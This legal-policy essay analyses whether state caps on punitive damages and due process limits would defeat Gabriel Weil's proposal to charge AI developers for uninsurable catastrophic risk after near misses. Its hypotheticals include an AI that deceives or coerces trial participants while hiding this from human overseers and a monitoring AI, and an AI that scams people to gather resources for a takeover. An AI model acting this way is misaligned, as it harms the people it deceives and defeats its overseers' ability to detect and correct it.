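# State caps on punitive damages and liability for AI catastrophe

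## The proposal to charge AI developers for catastrophes that have not happened

Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of what a plaintiff has lost, to punish the defendant and deter others. Many US states cap them by statute. The caps matter to the debate about artificial intelligence because the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts impose very large punitive damages on AI developers after fairly small accidents. The awards would charge developers for catastrophes so large that nobody could ever collect the damages. Whether the caps defeat this plan depends first on how large the awards must be.

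The law in question is tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, such as car accidents, medical malpractice, defective products and physical assaults. An injured person who sues and wins is awarded compensatory damages, money to make up for the harm suffered. Usually the plaintiff must prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. For some unusually dangerous activities, courts instead apply strict liability, under which the defendant pays for the harm it caused without proof of carelessness. Punitive damages are harder to get because existing law requires malice, recklessness or similar conduct (the fault threshold). The Supreme Court also reads the Constitution as limiting their size (the due process limit).

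Damages also influence people who have not yet had an accident. When one company sells an AI system to another, the price does not reflect the danger to bystanders, who have no part in the sale. Weil explains in an April 2024 interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that liability can correct this. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it does will weigh that harm against its profits, much as it would if its own people were injured.

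### Why the threat of damages stops working

The threat of liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Economists call a firm with too few assets to cover its liabilities judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists this first among the conditions that distort a firm's incentive to take care.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) illustrates how large the distortion can be. In its example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Society would want the comprehensive regime, which costs $190 million more than the basic one but removes a further $1.8 billion of expected harm.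 But the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so the same step is worth only $45 million to it (0.9% of $5 billion), and it will buy only the basic regime.

Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should apply negligence rather than strict liability to such harms, because a developer that can escape liability altogether by taking reasonable care has more to gain from each precaution. By his own figures, though, a developer with the basic regime in place has an expected loss of $50 million (1% of $5 billion), so certain immunity is worth at most that much. That would barely justify the extra $40 million for the advanced regime and is far less than the extra $190 million for the comprehensive one. Negligence liability also requires courts that still function after the catastrophe.

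Weil calls a risk uninsurable when no one could collect a damages award for the harm from the developer or an insurer. Examples include human extinction and a disaster that leaves no functioning legal system, but most uninsurable risks may be less extreme. Weil puts the ceiling of current insurance policies at around $10 billion, which would cover about a thousand deaths at the roughly $10 million US regulators assign to a life. His paper set the threshold for uninsurability at $1 trillion, but he would now start from the lower figure and let a developer prove that it can insure itself for more.

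### Polinsky and Shavell's rule

Economists already had an answer to a related problem, that of wrongdoers who often escape liability. Versions of it go back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. The modern version comes from Polinsky and Shavell (1998). *Punitive Damages* argues that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only where the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability, and that the award should offset that chance.

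If an injurer pays for a harm H with probability p, total damages should be H/p. Suppose a factory causes leaks that do $1 million of harm each, and victims trace only one leak in four back to it. If a court awards $1 million each time, the factory pays an average of $250,000 per leak. Damages of four times the harm, $1 million compensatory and $3 million punitive, bring the average back to $1 million. This calculation does not depend on how wicked the factory's managers were. Polinsky and Shavell therefore criticised the weight that courts give to the reprehensibility of the defendant's conduct and to its wealth, although they allowed that punitive damages may also serve to strip people of illicit gains from malicious acts. Weil admits that courts have not adopted the rule. He suggests this is partly because many lawyers see punitive damages as a way of expressing society's disapproval,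 which fits poorly with a defendant who did nothing outrageous.

In the limiting case, an uninsurable catastrophe, the developer never pays, so p is zero and H/p is undefined. A court also has no lawsuit in which to award damages, so the charge has to attach to some other event.

### How the award works

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposed attaching this charge to near misses. A near miss is a compensable harm, small enough for the responsible party to pay for in full, that shows a much larger catastrophe could have happened. The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish the paper in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

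Weil's standard example appears in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024). An AI system is running a clinical trial for a risky new drug and cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly. It deceives or coerces people into taking part, and conceals this from its human overseers and from a second, more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants ill and they sue. The system plainly did not do what its deployers wanted. Its failure hurt a limited number of people, but the deployers could not have been confident beforehand that the harm would be limited. A system with the same fault and more ambitious goals might have hidden the fault until it could do far more damage. Another near miss, which Weil mentions on AXRP, would be a system that scams people online to gather resources for a takeover but is shut down first.

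In such a case the jury would award the usual compensatory damages and then estimate the uninsurable risk that the developer took when it trained or deployed the system. The plaintiffs would divide that sum as punitive damages. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), gives a formula for each plaintiff's part:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages for this plaintiff.
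- N is the total expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct: the probability of each possible catastrophe times its size, added up.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected compensable harm from the defendant's conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
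- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

The first fraction divides N among the victims according to their losses. The second shifts money toward the injuries most closely tied to the catastrophe, so a plaintiff the system deceived might collect more than one harmed by an ordinary software fault.

N is hard to estimate. Weil suggests that experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test how likely the system is to be capable of each and, if it is capable, how likely it would be to act on that capability. The total expected harm would be a lower bound for N, since the experts will have missed some ways. The estimate must be what a reasonable person would have made at the time of training or deployment, with the information the developer had or should have had.

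In the clinical trial example, Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so N is $2 billion. Because all the plaintiffs suffered the same kind of injury, the elasticities cancel, and each plaintiff collects one hundredth of N, or $20 million, which is 200 times their compensatory award.

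Even this figure is too low unless the near miss was certain to happen. The developer decides whether to deploy before knowing if it will have to pay, so its incentive depends on the award multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the near miss had a 10% chance of happening, an award of $2 billion amounts to an expected payment of $200 million, a tenth of the risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the risk.

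| Chance of the near miss | Punitive damages needed | Per plaintiff | Multiple of compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 |
| 10% | $20 billion | $200 million | 2,000 |
| 1% | $200 billion | $2 billion | 20,000 |

The formula can produce these larger awards, depending on how one reads CT, so a statute that adopted it would have to define the term. If CT is the harm that the developer should have expected in advance, it is $1 million (a 10% chance of $10 million). Each plaintiff's loss is then a tenth of CT, and the hundred plaintiffs together collect ten times N, or $20 billion. But Weil also describes estimating CT as working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is $10 million and the plaintiffs together collect N, or $2 billion.

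The definition of CT affects developers' behaviour as well as the size of the award. Suppose a developer finds a cheap way to halve the chance of a near miss without making a catastrophe any less likely. If CT is actual harm, this halves the developer's expected punitive damages. If CT is harm expected in advance, the award for a near miss doubles, so the developer gains nothing, at least until the award exceeds what it can pay.

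Weil, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), recognises the danger that companies will eliminate the near misses and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. He relies on the elasticities to prevent this, but they can do so only in part because the formula uses their ratio. If every compensable harm is equally connected with the catastrophe, EP equals EA, and the plaintiffs collect all of N however weak that connection is.

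### Objections, and a rival scheme

Trout, an early critic, objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the proposal is an unprecedented use of punitive damages, might violate the due process clause, and would require a change throughout tort law. Weil largely agrees that this use would be new. Courts have used punitive damages to make up for harms that happened but never reached a court, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harms that did not happen. He also does not think courts could abolish the fault threshold for AI cases alone. He therefore expects any change to come from legislation.

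Trout also doubts that courts will find many compensable harms that correlate with uninsurable risks, and he expects their estimates of the correlation to be ad hoc and erratic. A developer would then get only a noisy signal about what to fix, and might decide that a strong legal team is a safer investment than safety research.

Weil responds to such worries by arguing that juries do not have to be accurate. Developers respond to what they expect to pay, so awards only need to track the risk "very roughly noisily" without being systematically too high or too low. Experts for both parties would testify, as they do now about pain and suffering or lost earnings.

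There is some evidence against this. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi gave 353 people eligible for jury service numerical instructions for setting punitive damages and asked them to decide a series of cases. Few arrived at the correct figure for deterrence. Participants who had heard a number from the plaintiff's lawyer, or from media coverage of similar awards, tended to drop the formula and follow that number. This second finding is more damaging to Weil's reply because such errors do not average out, since a plaintiff's lawyer has no reason to suggest a low figure.

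Erratic jury awards bring back a little of the problem that the punitive damages were supposed to solve, even if the awards are right on average. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, and juries award nothing half the time and $40 billion the other half. A developer that can pay at most $25 billion expects to pay only $12.5 billion, because it cannot pay the rest of a $40 billion award.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a stricter formula that would leave juries less discretion. Punitive damages would increase with the number of items a case meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the checklist arbitrary and doubts that its items have yes-or-no answers. He does not object in principle to a legislature writing a good formula into a statute, but he does not think anyone has one yet.

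Trout would rather have the government act as insurer. Every developer that trains a model above a set threshold of computing power would have to join an indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the risk, as estimated by a regular survey of experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Under certain conditions, respondents score best by answering honestly. Because developers have a motive to play down the danger, the agency could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout wants the fee to follow risk closely because the fee in the older nuclear scheme did not. The government calculated that fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, which gave operators no reason to run the plant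 more carefully.

The fee's great advantage is that the developer pays it before anything goes wrong. It does not depend on a near miss, a plaintiff or punitive damages, so the caps would not apply to it. The survey is its weak point, because large sums would depend on the truth serum, which Trout concedes needs more testing.

Weil's general argument against taxing AI risk in advance also applies here. He says in AXRP that nobody can yet tell before deployment how dangerous a particular system is, whereas a jury sees how the system failed. This helps the jury somewhat, but less than it seems. For estimating N, Weil instructs the experts not to raise or lower their probabilities because the near miss happened, since the developer could not have known of it. The failure may still show what the developer ought to have noticed and point the experts to the right scenarios. Otherwise, the jury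 faces much the same question as Trout's respondents.

The proposal's most serious weakness, which Weil himself states, is that developers and their insurers may rationally go on taking too much uninsurable risk if they can be confident that near misses are very unlikely. The proposal can work without a near miss ever happening, so long as developers expect that a dangerous system would probably produce one before it produced a catastrophe. A system capable enough to hide its faults until it can do enormous harm might give no such warning. In the table, the award required at a 10% chance of a near miss is already twice the $10 billion that Weil takes as the limit of current insurance, and at 1% few companies could pay it. Weil has said that he sees no strong reason to think near misses will be that unlikely, and that other policies would be necessary if they were.

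Weil names the fault threshold and the due process limit among the legal barriers. In the abstract of his paper, he adds measures that only a legislature could enact, such as compulsory liability insurance and an AI safety fund that would receive part of the punitive damages. He does not mention the state caps in either place, although abolishing the fault threshold by statute would not by itself remove them.

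## Why many states cap punitive damages

States adopted caps on punitive damages as part of the tort reforms of the 1980s and 1990s. A legislature that considers an exception for AI developers will hear the same arguments for caps. Some apply more strongly to Weil's award than to ordinary punitive damages, and others hardly apply to it.

### How the caps came about

Punitive damages come from eighteenth-century England. In *Huckle v. Money*, agents of George III searching for the writers of a seditious pamphlet detained a journeyman printer for six hours. A jury awarded him almost 300 times his weekly wage, and the court let the award stand. He had lost less than a week's work, so the award was a higher multiple of his financial loss than the 200 in Weil's clinical trial example.

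Punitive awards in the United States stayed rare and modest until the 1970s, according to *Unfinished Business* (Tager, Nemetz and Longoria-Green, 2023). Three lawyers at Mayer Brown wrote it for the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which represents the businesses that pay these awards. Its best-known example is a 1978 verdict in which a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million over the Pinto, a car that Ford allegedly knew was prone to catastrophic fires. In Cook County, which contains Chicago, the average punitive award in business and contract cases rose from $9,000 in the early 1960s to $624,000 in the early 1980s, adjusted for inflation. The median rose much less, to $149,000, so a few very large awards account for much of the increase in the average.

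During the liability insurance crisis of 1984 to 1986, premiums jumped and some businesses could not buy coverage. Legislatures responded by limiting tort suits, and punitive damages were often a top priority. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi 1998) points out that legislatures chose simple caps over the finer criteria that economists recommended. No state tied the award to the injurer's chance of escaping liability, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend. Their rule calls for the largest awards when that chance is highest, so a cap falls furthest short of the recommended award in those cases.

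Twenty-three states have a general cap on punitive damages in their statutes, according to *Damages Caps in Product Liability Cases*, a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker last updated in July 2024. Tavrn (2025), a legal technology company, gives the same number. The count includes Georgia and Nevada, which exempt product liability claims, and Missouri and Tennessee, where courts have ruled against the caps. It excludes Connecticut, whose cap covers only product liability. Some states set the cap at a fixed sum, others at a multiple of compensatory damages, and many at whichever is greater. California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, has no cap, and neither does New York.

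### How common large awards are

Most defendants never face punitive damages. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that state courts held about 25,000 tort and contract trials in 2005. Plaintiffs won 14,359 of them and received punitive damages in 700, or 5%. The median punitive award was $64,000, and about 90 of the awards (13%) were $1 million or more.

Tager and colleagues, lawyers for the Chamber, searched for verdicts from 2016 to 2022 with at least $25 million in punitive damages, leaving out the two pandemic years, and found between 16 and 33 a year. In 2022 the median of these was more than $87 million and the mean more than $690 million. These figures don't describe a typical award, because the search excluded smaller ones, but they do show that the 2005 median is a poor guide to the largest award a large company might face.

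### Unpredictable awards

The argument that most persuaded the federal courts is that juries' punitive awards are unpredictable. The U.S. Supreme Court made this argument in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), a case about the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The Court accepted that recent studies undercut much of the criticism of punitive damages. In one study of state trials, the median punitive award was only 0.62 times the compensatory damages. But the mean was 2.90 times, and the Court considered the main problem to be how widely awards varied.

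The Court took its figures from an article by Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010). In *Variability in Punitive Damages*, they reply that their findings do not support the Court's concern and that the high and variable ratio is a statistical artefact. A review in the online journal Jotwell notes that, in their data, both the mean and the median ratio were below 3 once compensatory damages exceeded $1 million.

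An earlier study by Eisenberg and others covered nearly 3,000 trials in 75 counties and found that a punitive award could be estimated by raising the compensatory award to the power 0.782 and multiplying by 8.117. This gives about $66,000 for compensatory damages of $100,000, and about $400,000 for $1 million. In *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages* (1998), Viscusi objects that a company choosing its safety measures does not yet know the compensatory award. The study's model also explained only 12% of the variation in whether juries awarded punitive damages at all. The largest awards are even harder to predict. In *Bringing Predictability to the Chaos of Punitive Damages* (2022), McMichael and Viscusi analysed 167 awards of more than $100 million and judged their size about as predictable as the number of deaths in a catastrophic flood.

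Developers could not use past cases to predict the award Weil proposes, because it would depart from whatever pattern those cases show. A plaintiff with $100,000 of harm would collect $20 million, about 300 times what the Eisenberg formula predicts. Developers could apply Weil's formula before deployment, but the result depends on an estimate of a very small probability. If one jury puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.2% and another puts it at 1%, the expected harm, N, is $2 billion for the first jury and $10 billion for the second.

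There is reason to expect such errors, and to expect them to be overestimates. Viscusi surveyed almost a hundred judges and found that they overestimated small risks, as the general public does. When the possible loss was extremely large, they tended to award punitive damages even against firms that had passed the usual economic test for negligence. Viscusi illustrates the mistake with a one-in-a-million chance of a $3 billion loss, which a company could remove for $10,000. The expected loss is $3,000, so the precaution is not worth $10,000, but after the accident a jury may compare $10,000 with $3 billion without considering how unlikely the loss was. Weil's formula guards against this mistake by making the jury multiply the loss by its probability, but it does not correct a probability that the jury has set too high.

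Caps deal with the problem by fixing the maximum in advance. They also give defendants fair notice of how severe a penalty could be, which the Supreme Court has held is required. But a company that knows the most it can lose may treat that sum as a cost of doing business. *Checks and Balances on Punitive Damages*, from the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes caps, warns that further limits would leave the remedy too inflexible to protect the public. A statute containing Weil's formula would give developers notice of how damages are calculated but not of the amount, which is what matters to a company worried about insolvency.

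### Windfalls, repeated punishment and useful products

Punitive damages go to plaintiffs whom the court has already compensated, and their lawyers take a share. Viscusi calls this a windfall. David Luban, a legal philosopher who defends punitive damages, sees it as a bounty that makes suits worth bringing. Viscusi answers that the bounty goes to the wrong cases, because punitive damages tend to accompany large compensatory awards, while the claims that lack a lawyer are small.

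Weil's plaintiffs would receive a very large windfall. A state can remove it by taking part of the award itself, which leaves the defendant paying the same amount. Alaska already sends half of every punitive award to its general fund, according to Butler Snow's *50-State Survey of Statutory Caps on Damages*, and the Center for Justice & Democracy counted eight states with some kind of sharing rule. A cap is a clumsy response to the windfall because the objection is about who gets the money, and a cap also reduces what the defendant pays.

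A company that injures thousands of people with one decision can face punitive damages in thousands of suits, with each jury punishing the same decision again. Stephen McConnell, writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, endorses the law professor James Henderson's argument that punishment in such cases becomes wholly disproportionate. Caps help only a little because they limit each award but not the number of suits, and the total allowed under a cap set as a multiple of compensatory damages grows with every new plaintiff.

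Weil's formula does better in principle, because it divides a single sum among all the victims. It could still make the developer pay too much if victims sue at different times and courts take CT to be the harm done so far. Suppose 50 participants in the clinical trial sue first and the jury does not know of any others. Each collects one fiftieth of N, for a total of $2 billion. If 50 more then sue, a second jury that counts all 100 will award each newcomer one hundredth of N, bringing the developer's total to $3 billion. A statute would have to prevent this, either by defining CT as the harm expected in advance or by bringing all the claims before one court.

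The remaining argument for caps is that fear of liability keeps useful products off the market. Viscusi notes that every product carries some risk, so a company facing random awards may leave a market or decide not to launch a new product. The judges in his survey preferred old products with known risks to new ones that were safer but less well understood, a bias that would strongly disadvantage AI.

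Weil could reply that his award is supposed to keep systems off the market when their expected harm exceeds their benefits. But it would also keep out some systems whose benefits exceed their expected harm, because a developer does not collect all the benefits. Suppose a system would earn its developer $1 billion, bring total benefits of $5 billion, and have an expected harm of $2 billion. The developer would shelve it, although society would have been $3 billion better off with it. Caps are a poor remedy for this too, because they would equally protect a developer whose system had the same expected harm but total benefits of only $1.5 billion.

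### Whether punitive damages deter

All of this depends on punitive damages changing behaviour. Viscusi tested this by comparing Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington, which generally do not allow punitive damages, with the rest of the country. If punitive damages deter, those four states should be more dangerous than the others.

| Measure | Four states without punitive damages | Other states and DC |
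|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–92 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Facilities that reduced toxic discharges | 36% | 36% |
| Deaths from complications of medical care per 100,000 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| All accidental deaths per 100,000 | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| Insurance premiums per resident | $988 | $1,002 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and regressions that controlled for factors such as income and industry mix showed no deterrent effect either. Viscusi concluded that the law should abolish punitive damages against companies in environmental and safety cases. He disclosed that Exxon had helped pay for the research. Multinational Monitor (1999), a magazine critical of large companies, pointed out that Exxon was then appealing a $5 billion punitive award for the Valdez spill.

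Luban's *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages* (1998) claimed to find thirteen errors in Viscusi's argument, and Eisenberg's *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages* (1998) also replied to it. Luban's main statistical objection was that a national company may take the same precautions everywhere, so the four states without punitive damages benefit from their use in the other 46. Viscusi answered that he had chosen mostly local risks and left out nationally marketed products such as cars. He added that differences between states in workers' compensation do affect safety at work, and that neither critic had produced any evidence of deterrence. He conceded that his data could not prove that punitive damages have no deterrent effect.

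Viscusi is more convincing than Luban on chemical spills and surgery, but Luban's objection is much stronger for AI because a developer normally sells the same model in every state. The comparison also tests only a weak form of punitive damages. If 5% of winning plaintiffs receive them and the median award is $64,000, most companies have little reason to take them into account. A null result under those conditions is weak evidence about the effect of a rule that would reliably charge a developer billions.

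Luban also defends punitive damages on the ground that punishing wrongdoers is worthwhile in itself, whether or not it deters. Weil cannot rely on this defence, because he wants to impose punitive damages on developers whose conduct may not have been outrageous. If those damages fail to deter, there is little other reason to award them.

*The Punitive Damages Calculus* (McMichael and Viscusi, 2017) used samples of state trial verdicts and found that caps reduced the size of punitive awards but not how often courts made them. A 2019 article by the same researchers, reviewed in Jotwell, found that caps made awards over $100 million rarer, but that those that still occurred were no smaller. Exceptions in many statutes may explain this, since they can remove the cap entirely for certain conduct.

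### Challenges in state courts

Plaintiffs have often argued that caps violate state constitutions, usually because they override the jury. Courts have divided. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the state's cap in *Arbino v. Johnson & Johnson* (2007), and Faegre Drinker lists similar rulings in Indiana and Alabama. In *Rhyne v. K-Mart* (2002), the North Carolina Court of Appeals rejected challenges based on the right to a jury, the separation of powers, due process and equal protection, among other grounds.

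Missouri's Supreme Court, by contrast, held in *Lewellen v. Franklin* (2014) that the state's cap violated the right to a jury trial. Faegre Drinker still lists the cap as law, while Butler Snow treats it as void. Both views have some support, because the ruling protects the kinds of claim that juries already decided when Missouri adopted its first constitution in 1820, and the cap can still apply to claims that a modern statute created. The cap might therefore apply to a new statutory claim for AI accidents but not to an ordinary negligence suit.

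A federal appeals court ruled against Tennessee's cap, but federal courts do not have the final say on a state's constitution. Two Montana trial courts struck down that state's cap in 2014. Arkansas differs because its constitution expressly forbids the legislature to limit damages for injuries to people or property. The Arkansas Supreme Court relied on that clause, not on the jury's role, in *Bayer CropScience v. Schafer* (2011).

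Where the jury's role does matter, courts that uphold caps can cite *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman* (2001), a US Supreme Court decision on how closely appeals courts should review punitive awards. The Court reasoned that a plaintiff's loss is a fact for the jury to find, whereas the level of punitive damages expresses moral condemnation and is not really a fact. This reasoning applies poorly to Weil's award, because his jury would estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe, which looks much more like finding a fact. In a footnote, the Court also left open how it would treat a state that told juries to award exactly the sum needed for optimal deterrence. If a state adopted Weil's formula and kept its cap, plaintiffs would have a better constitutional argument against the cap than they have now.

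## Working out how much of an award survives

Where courts have upheld a cap, a judge who receives a $2 billion verdict in the clinical trial case will have to cut it. The size of the cut depends on whether the developer's conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages, which state's law applies, whether an exception lifts the cap, how much the cap allows, and whether the Constitution allows that much.

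### The fault threshold

The Ohio Revised Code's *Punitive or exemplary damages* requires a plaintiff to show malice or "aggravated or egregious fraud" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is normal in civil cases. For defective products, a separate section, *Punitive or exemplary damages from manufacturer or supplier* (2019), requires flagrant disregard for people's safety. The Code of Georgia (2024) lists more kinds of conduct, the last of which is a lack of care so complete that it suggests conscious indifference to the consequences. California has no cap but requires malice, oppression or fraud.

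The clinical trial case would probably fail at this point. The AI system deceived the participants, but it is not the defendant. Even if a court treated the system as the developer's agent, Ohio makes a principal pay punitive damages for an agent's fraud only if the principal knowingly authorised, joined in or ratified it. Here the system hid the fraud from everyone. Weil accepts that plaintiffs are unlikely to prove malice or recklessness in most cases of AI harm. Under present law, then, the usual punitive award for a near miss is zero, and the cap has no effect.

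A jury could find conscious indifference if a developer's own tests showed the system deceiving its monitors and the developer deployed it anyway. This gives developers a reason to test less, because a test that finds a problem can be ruinous in court. Georgia's wording might still cover a developer that did no testing at all.

Alabama's threshold for punitive damages, set out in *Punitive Damages Not to Be Awarded Other Than Where Clear and Convincing* (2026), does not apply to wrongful death suits, and neither does its cap. The state also treats all wrongful death damages as punitive and allows them for ordinary negligence. If the drug had killed a participant there, the family could ask for Weil's award without having to meet the threshold or stay under the cap, though the due process limit would still apply.

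The rest of the calculation supposes that the plaintiffs meet the threshold, or that a legislature has removed it.

### Which state's law applies

*Taming Blockbuster Punitive Damages* points out that a state's cap applies only to damages under that state's law. Suppose a developer trained and released the system in San Francisco and the participants fell ill in Atlanta. California law doesn't cap punitive damages, but under Georgia law most plaintiffs can collect no more than $250,000 each.

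The court that hears the case uses its own state's rules to decide which state's law applies. Georgia, Alabama and Virginia keep the traditional rule of applying the law of the place of injury, so participants who sued in Atlanta would face Georgia's cap. Ohio and Florida apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. That is usually the place of injury too, but courts using this approach can choose the law for each issue separately. Since punitive damages are supposed to punish and deter conduct, there is a good argument for deciding them under the law of the place where the conduct happened.

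California courts compare the interests of the states involved. The participants would probably do best to sue there and argue that California has a strong interest in what its companies release, while Georgia gains little from protecting a company based elsewhere. The developer would reply that Georgia passed its cap to attract all businesses, including those from California. It is hard to predict who would win.

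If the place of conduct governed, developers would have a reason to move their training and deployment decisions to a state with a cap. Moving them would not avoid a place-of-injury rule, but under that rule one accident could fall under several caps if the participants lived in different states.

### Exceptions

Georgia does not cap punitive damages in product liability claims, so the parties would have reason to contest whether an AI system is a product or a service. Seventy-five percent of the award, after a share of the legal costs, goes to the state treasury, but this does not change what the developer pays. The much more important condition is that Georgia's courts allow only one punitive award against a defendant for any act or omission, however many claims arise from it. If one participant sues alone and collects a $20 million share, the other 99 can collect no punitive damages. To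 recover the full $2 billion, the participants would have to sue together and persuade the court to treat their shares as a single award.

Florida lifts its cap if the defendant had a specific intent to harm the claimant, according to the text published by FindLaw (2025). The developer had no such intent. Attributing the system's aims to the developer would not lift the cap either, because the system was trying to recruit people, not to make them ill. Ohio's exception is narrower because the defendant must have acted purposely or knowingly and have a felony conviction for the conduct behind the suit.

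Florida also has a higher cap for defendants whose only motive was unreasonable financial gain and whose managers actually knew that the conduct was dangerous and highly likely to injure someone. This describes a company that sells a product it knows will hurt people, but it is a poor fit for an AI developer, because a 0.2% chance of catastrophe is not a high likelihood and the near miss itself may have been improbable.

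Alabama exempts wrongful death suits, class actions and suits over intentional physical injury from its cap on punitive damages. The class action exemption would be the most useful to the participants, but courts are often reluctant to allow class actions over physical injuries because each person's illness may have a different cause and severity.

### Applying the cap

For the figures below, all 100 participants fell ill in the same state, sued together and won separate awards. As before, each lost $100,000.

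| State and type of case | Limit per participant | Total | Share of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $200,000 (twice compensatory damages) | $20 million | 1% |
| Georgia, ordinary tort | $250,000 | $25 million | 1.25% |
| Virginia | $350,000 | $35 million | 1.75% |
| Florida, ordinary cap | $500,000 | $50 million | 2.5% |
| Alabama, physical injury | $1.5 million, before inflation | $150 million | 7.5% |
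| Florida, higher cap | $2 million | $200 million | 10% |
| Georgia, product liability | None | $2 billion | 100% |
| California | None | $2 billion | 100% |

The Alabama figure is out of date. The Code of Alabama's *Punitive Damages Not to Exceed Certain Limits* (2023) provides for an inflation adjustment every three years from 2003. Consumer prices rose by about 70% between 2003 and the January 2024 adjustment, so the limit is probably now around $2.5 million per participant. That would bring the total to $250 million, or 12.5%. The statute sets a lower limit, $500,000 before inflation, for cases without physical injury, such as online fraud by an AI system.

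Virginia's figure depends on a disputed reading of its statute. The Code of Virginia's *Limitation on recovery of punitive damages* (1987) limits "the total amount awarded" in any action to $350,000. If that cap covers the whole lawsuit, the 100 participants would share $350,000, less than 0.02% of the award. The Fairfax County Circuit Court, a Virginia trial court, applied the cap per lawsuit in *Bavely v. Geneva Enters., Inc*, but it was deciding whether one plaintiff could collect the capped amount several times for different claims.

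The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit took the other view in *Sines v. Hill* (2024). Nine people had sued the organisers of the 2017 white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, and the jury awarded $24 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $350,000 in total, but the appeals court held that each plaintiff could receive up to $350,000. It noted that the statute mentions "all defendants" but not all plaintiffs, and that a shared cap would give plaintiffs "350,000 reasons not to join their claims". The court was only predicting what Virginia's Supreme Court would decide, but its prediction is sensible. The Supreme Court of Georgia had already read Georgia's cap the same way in *Bagley v. Shortt* (1991), for much the same reason.

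Alabama's fixed limit applies to each award on the jury's verdict form, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Davis v. White* (2024). The jury in that case had made single awards to married couples, and the court applied one limit to each couple's award. A badly drafted verdict form could therefore leave several plaintiffs sharing one limit. The court also applied the limit separately to awards for different claims, so a plaintiff who won on two claims that rested on different facts might collect up to the limit twice.

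Timing can matter even more than these details. Ohio lets a defendant block further punitive damages once it has paid earlier punitive awards for the same conduct totaling more than the new plaintiff could receive. Suppose the participants sue one after another and the first two collect $200,000 each. The developer has then paid $400,000, more than the $200,000 available to the third, so it can ask the court to refuse punitive damages to everyone else. A judge may make an exception if the earlier awards were "totally insufficient", but must subtract them from the new award, which would leave nothing in this case. Florida has a similar rule that can take effect after a single award, including one from another state.

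Ohio, Alabama, Florida and Virginia all forbid telling jurors about the cap. Experts might spend weeks arguing about the probability of a catastrophe before the judge replaces the jury's award with a figure unrelated to that probability. The reduction can be drastic even in ordinary cases. Horvitz & Levy's *Georgia Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of cap on punitive damages* (2023) describes one from $50 million to $250,000.

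### The due process limit

No court is likely to allow the full $2 billion that survives in two rows of the table. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court rejected a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 because BMW sold him a repainted car as new. The Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and how it compares with civil penalties for similar misconduct. Goldman and Levin's *State Farm at Three* treats the decision as a major step in restraining punitive damages.

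Weil's award does poorly on all of these. He wants it to apply to developers who were merely careless or not careless at all. The award is 200 times the compensatory damages. A fine in the millions for releasing an unsafe system would offer little support for an award in the billions. Weil's best argument from *Gore* is that the Court accepted a higher ratio where an injury is hard to detect, which is close to Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning.

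The Court became stricter in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). An insurer had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against the Campbells, who won $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey 2003) recounts that their lawyer had asked the Utah jury to punish the company's practices nationwide. The Court threw out the punitive award. It objected to punishing conduct in other states that had not harmed the Campbells, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional.

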